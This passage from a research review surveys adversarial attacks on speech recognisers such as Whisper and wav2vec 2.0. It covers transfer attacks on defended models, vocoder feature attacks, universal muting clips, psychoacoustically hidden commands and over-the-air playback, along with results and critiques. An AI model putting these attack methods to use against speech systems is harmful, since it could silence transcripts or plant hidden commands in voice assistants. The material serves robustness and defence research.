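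The developer trains on the same kind of perturbation that the tester will use, and an attacker who knows this can choose another kind. Nafez and colleagues tested such an attacker. The attacker applies the same defence to the public model, using different recordings, and then computes perturbations on the resulting copy. To prepare for this, TransferBreaker also trains on perturbations computed by combining the gradients of the public and private models. A further penalty keeps the private model's internal representation of attacked speech close to the public model's representation of clean speech.

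The table gives average WERs over Polish and Portuguese for the three models that they tested against both attackers (all but Whisper large-v3-turbo):

| Fine-tuning | No attack | Attack from the public model | Attack from a defended copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 12.9% | 91.4% | – |
| Ordinary adversarial | 17.2% | 37.6% | – |
| Perturbations from the public model only | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
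| Both kinds of perturbation | 16.5% | 28.9% | 45.2% |
| TransferBreaker | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

Training only on the public model's perturbations defends best against the expected attacker and worst against the informed one. TransferBreaker is a reasonable compromise, but the informed attacker still raises its word error rate to 37–49%, depending on the model and language. Using several checkpoints of the copy at once in the attack added another two or three points on Polish.

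Nafez and colleagues also tried seven other attacks from the public model. The best of these exceeded their own attack by 1.4 to 3.6 points in each case, so the 27.8% figure is slightly too low. Plain PGD with 1,000 steps did the most damage to the Portuguese version of Whisper medium, though their own attack beat it in several other cases.

### Noise made outside the waveform

The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (June 2026) gets around such defences by altering learned speech features and regenerating the audio with a vocoder. Liao, Zhang and colleagues limit the change to a tenth of the original features' size, and add one penalty for abrupt jumps in the features and another for extra high-frequency sound.

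They computed every attack on the undefended version of Whisper small, then tested it on that model and on four adversarially trained versions. The WERs on LibriSpeech were as follows:

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.8% | 5.7–5.9% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.1–9.8% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 30.3–39.1% |
| Features and vocoder | 75.4% | 67.2–71.3% |

The same altered recordings gave a WER of 53% on Whisper large, 42% on wav2vec 2.0 and 40% on HuBERT. Adversarial training on bounded waveform noise therefore doesn't protect against this attack, much as a model trained against one norm may be weak against another.

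The PGD row measures only how well PGD noise computed on the undefended model transfers to the defended ones. An attacker with the defended weights could do far more damage than 8% to 10%. VMI-FGSM, which adds its noise to the waveform in the usual way, already did three to four times as much.

The size of this attack is also hard to compare with the others. The vocoder rewrites every sample, so the new waveform can differ greatly from the original even where the two sound alike, and SNR no longer indicates how audible the change is. A limit of a tenth in feature space has no fixed relation to what people hear either. Regenerating the speech may cause some errors by itself, though the earlier vocoder defence for DeepSpeech 2 raised the error rate on clean speech by only about six points. Most importantly, the recogniser's errors are a failure of robustness only if people still hear the original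 words.

### Perturbations computed in advance

PGD needs the complete recording and then many passes through the model, so its perturbation is ready too late for live speech. *DUAP* (2026), which attacks speech recognition and speaker recognition together, gives this limitation as the reason researchers turned to universal perturbations, which an attacker can compute in advance.

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019), Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues used 5,000 recordings to make a nine-second perturbation for DeepSpeech. Their method was much the same as the one in Shah and colleagues' later benchmark. They counted the attack as successful when the number of changed characters exceeded half the length of the original transcript. With its peak 32 dB below the speech's peak, the perturbation succeeded on 89% of recordings not used to make it.

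Raising the limit by a third lowered the success rate to 88%. The higher limit still allowed the original perturbation, so the search had missed better ones. The original perturbation also worked on 42% of recordings with a different recogniser, based on WaveNet, and the one found at the higher limit worked on 63%. This is another case where attacks that only cause transcription errors transfer far better than attacks that force a chosen sentence.

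In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) added a 0.64-second clip before otherwise unchanged speech. The clip makes Whisper's end marker the most likely first token, so the transcript is empty. They made one clip for each of eight Whisper models. Success rates were 97.8% to 99.7% on unseen audiobook recordings and above 92% on TED talks, television broadcasts and volunteers' recordings. Most failures were on long recordings.

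The clips transfer less reliably to other tasks and models. When Raina and colleagues had Whisper translate French into English instead of transcribing English, the clip still silenced the tiny model 99.9% of the time but the medium model only 10.5%. A clip made for one model is unlikely to work on another, though an attacker can train one clip on several known models at once.

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, found that the clip still worked on the English-only tiny and small models at a quarter of the amplitude, which is 12 dB quieter, or at that amplitude with a length of about 0.4 seconds. They saw no transfer between these two models. The clip for one muted none of the other's transcripts and left its WER roughly unchanged.

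They also tried simple defences. Removing frequencies above roughly 6,500 to 7,000 Hz weakened the attack, while the mu-law compression used in telephony had no effect. The attacker made the clip without knowing about the filter, so the filter may not work against a new clip computed with it in place. Most of the results also come from a single run.

A universal perturbation is the same whatever the speaker says. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that fits the noise to what the speaker is likely to say next. The attack transcribes the first few seconds of speech and uses a language model to predict the next words. A separate network then turns the audio and the predicted text into three seconds of noise for the upcoming speech. Computing the noise takes about 0.6 seconds on average. At 20 dB, the attack raised the WER of wav2vec 2.0 from 2.1% to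 35.6%, about three times the damage of the best earlier live attack. The predicted words accounted for up to 20 points of WER.

When the noise could start without delay, this attack beat a PGD attack that had the complete recording. Xie and colleagues take this as proof of how useful the predicted words are. A weak PGD baseline is a more likely explanation, since PGD had the same SNR limit and more information. The 35.6% result is still valid, but the comparison with PGD doesn't show how close a live attack can come to the worst case.

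### What people can hear

How noticeable a sound is depends on its frequency and on the other sounds around it. A loud tone makes the ear less sensitive to quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, an effect called masking. MP3 compression uses masking to discard parts of a recording that listeners would not notice were missing. L∞ and L2 limits do not account for masking. Xie and colleagues reject norms for this reason and use SNR instead, but an SNR limit is also an L2 limit, so it treats noise hidden under a loud vowel the same as equally strong noise in a pause.

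In their 2018 attack on Kaldi, Schönherr and colleagues limited the noise with hearing thresholds instead of a norm. They used the hearing model from MP3 compression to compute how loud a sound must be for people to hear it at each frequency in each short time slice. They then kept the noise close to these thresholds and measured its audibility as the average number of decibels by which it exceeded them. If the threshold at one point is 30 dB, noise at 34 dB counts as 4 dB and noise at 25 dB counts as zero.

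An allowance sets how far the noise may go above the threshold. The table shows the allowance's effect on speech recordings after 500 steps. The SNR column covers only the examples that worked.

| Allowance | SNR | Average excess | WER against the attacker's sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No thresholds | 15.9 dB | 10.1 dB | 2.1% |
| 40 dB | 17.9 dB | 6.5 dB | 11.1% |
| 20 dB | 21.8 dB | 5.5 dB | 36.4% |
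| 0 dB | 19.4 dB | 3.1 dB | 138.2% |

An allowance of 20 dB gives quieter noise than an allowance of zero when measured by SNR, but louder noise when measured by average excess. Listeners slightly preferred the zero setting, although the difference was not significant.

The last column shows that staying close to the thresholds makes the attack harder. More steps largely make up for this. When Schönherr and colleagues ran the attack for up to 5,000 steps, it produced the exact sentence for at least 91% of recordings at each of the three allowances. Music hid the noise better than speech did. When the attack was not constrained by the thresholds, the noise exceeded them by about half as much on average in music as in speech.

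They also ran two listening tests, both with headphones in a soundproofed room. In the first, 22 people typed out what they heard. Their WER was 12.59% on the original recordings and 12.61% on the adversarial ones, and nobody made out the hidden command, even when the noise played alone. In the second, listeners rated sound quality compared with the original. They normally gave the adversarial versions lower marks, so many could hear a difference, though the versions made with thresholds did better than those made without them. The second test is stricter than real use because a victim would have no original to compare with.

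Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) also relied on masking in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. According to *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, they wanted the noise to be inaudible and to still work despite the effects of its surroundings. These aims conflict, because noise just below the threshold of hearing leaves little margin for distortion on the way to a microphone.

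### Through a loudspeaker

Ordinary speech from a loudspeaker can trigger a voice assistant, because recognisers are built to understand speech in any room. Schönherr and colleagues mention that Amazon's devices once reacted to a purchase command in a television commercial. Adversarial noise is much more fragile, as Carlini and Wagner's basic examples had shown, and Schönherr and colleagues fed their own files straight into Kaldi rather than playing them aloud.

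In a room, the microphone picks up the direct sound and many delayed, weaker echoes from the walls and furniture. At 4,000 Hz, an echo that travels 4.3 centimetres further than the direct sound arrives half a cycle late and partly cancels it. Moving the microphone a few centimetres can therefore change which parts of the perturbation are weakened. The loudspeaker and microphone also strengthen some frequencies and weaken others.

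To make adversarial audio work over the air, attackers average the loss over many possible distortions, as they do against randomised defences. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) simulated more than 700 rooms, the limits of ordinary loudspeakers and microphones, and random shifts in timing. He played each adversarial recording ten times through a portable loudspeaker and recorded it with a laptop. An attempt counted as a success only if wav2vec 2.0 output the exact target sentence.

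The best recording succeeded in four of ten playbacks, with an average WER of 9% against the target. Without the simulated rooms, the attack never succeeded and the WER was about 87%. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%, and the test covered only one set-up with a known model. The successful recording took 11.5 hours to compute, and people still heard the perturbation as noise.

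Protopopov added a masking penalty to make the noise less audible. With all the simulations in use, it raised the attack's success rate from zero to 40%, although Protopopov had expected it to make the attack less reliable. Without the penalty, the computation stopped as soon as the model transcribed the target sentence in every simulated room, after about an hour. When the penalty was used, it increased after each such success, and the attack had to succeed in all the rooms again. The extra hours of computation could have made the perturbation more robust, regardless of the penalty's direct effect. Running the version without the penalty for equally long would test this.

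Protopopov stopped at 15% of his target penalty level because the time needed grew so quickly with the strength of the penalty. His results leave open whether a perturbation can survive playback and also go unheard. They show that an attacker who has the model's weights can sometimes make it transcribe a chosen sentence from audio played over the air, but with noise that people nearby can hear.
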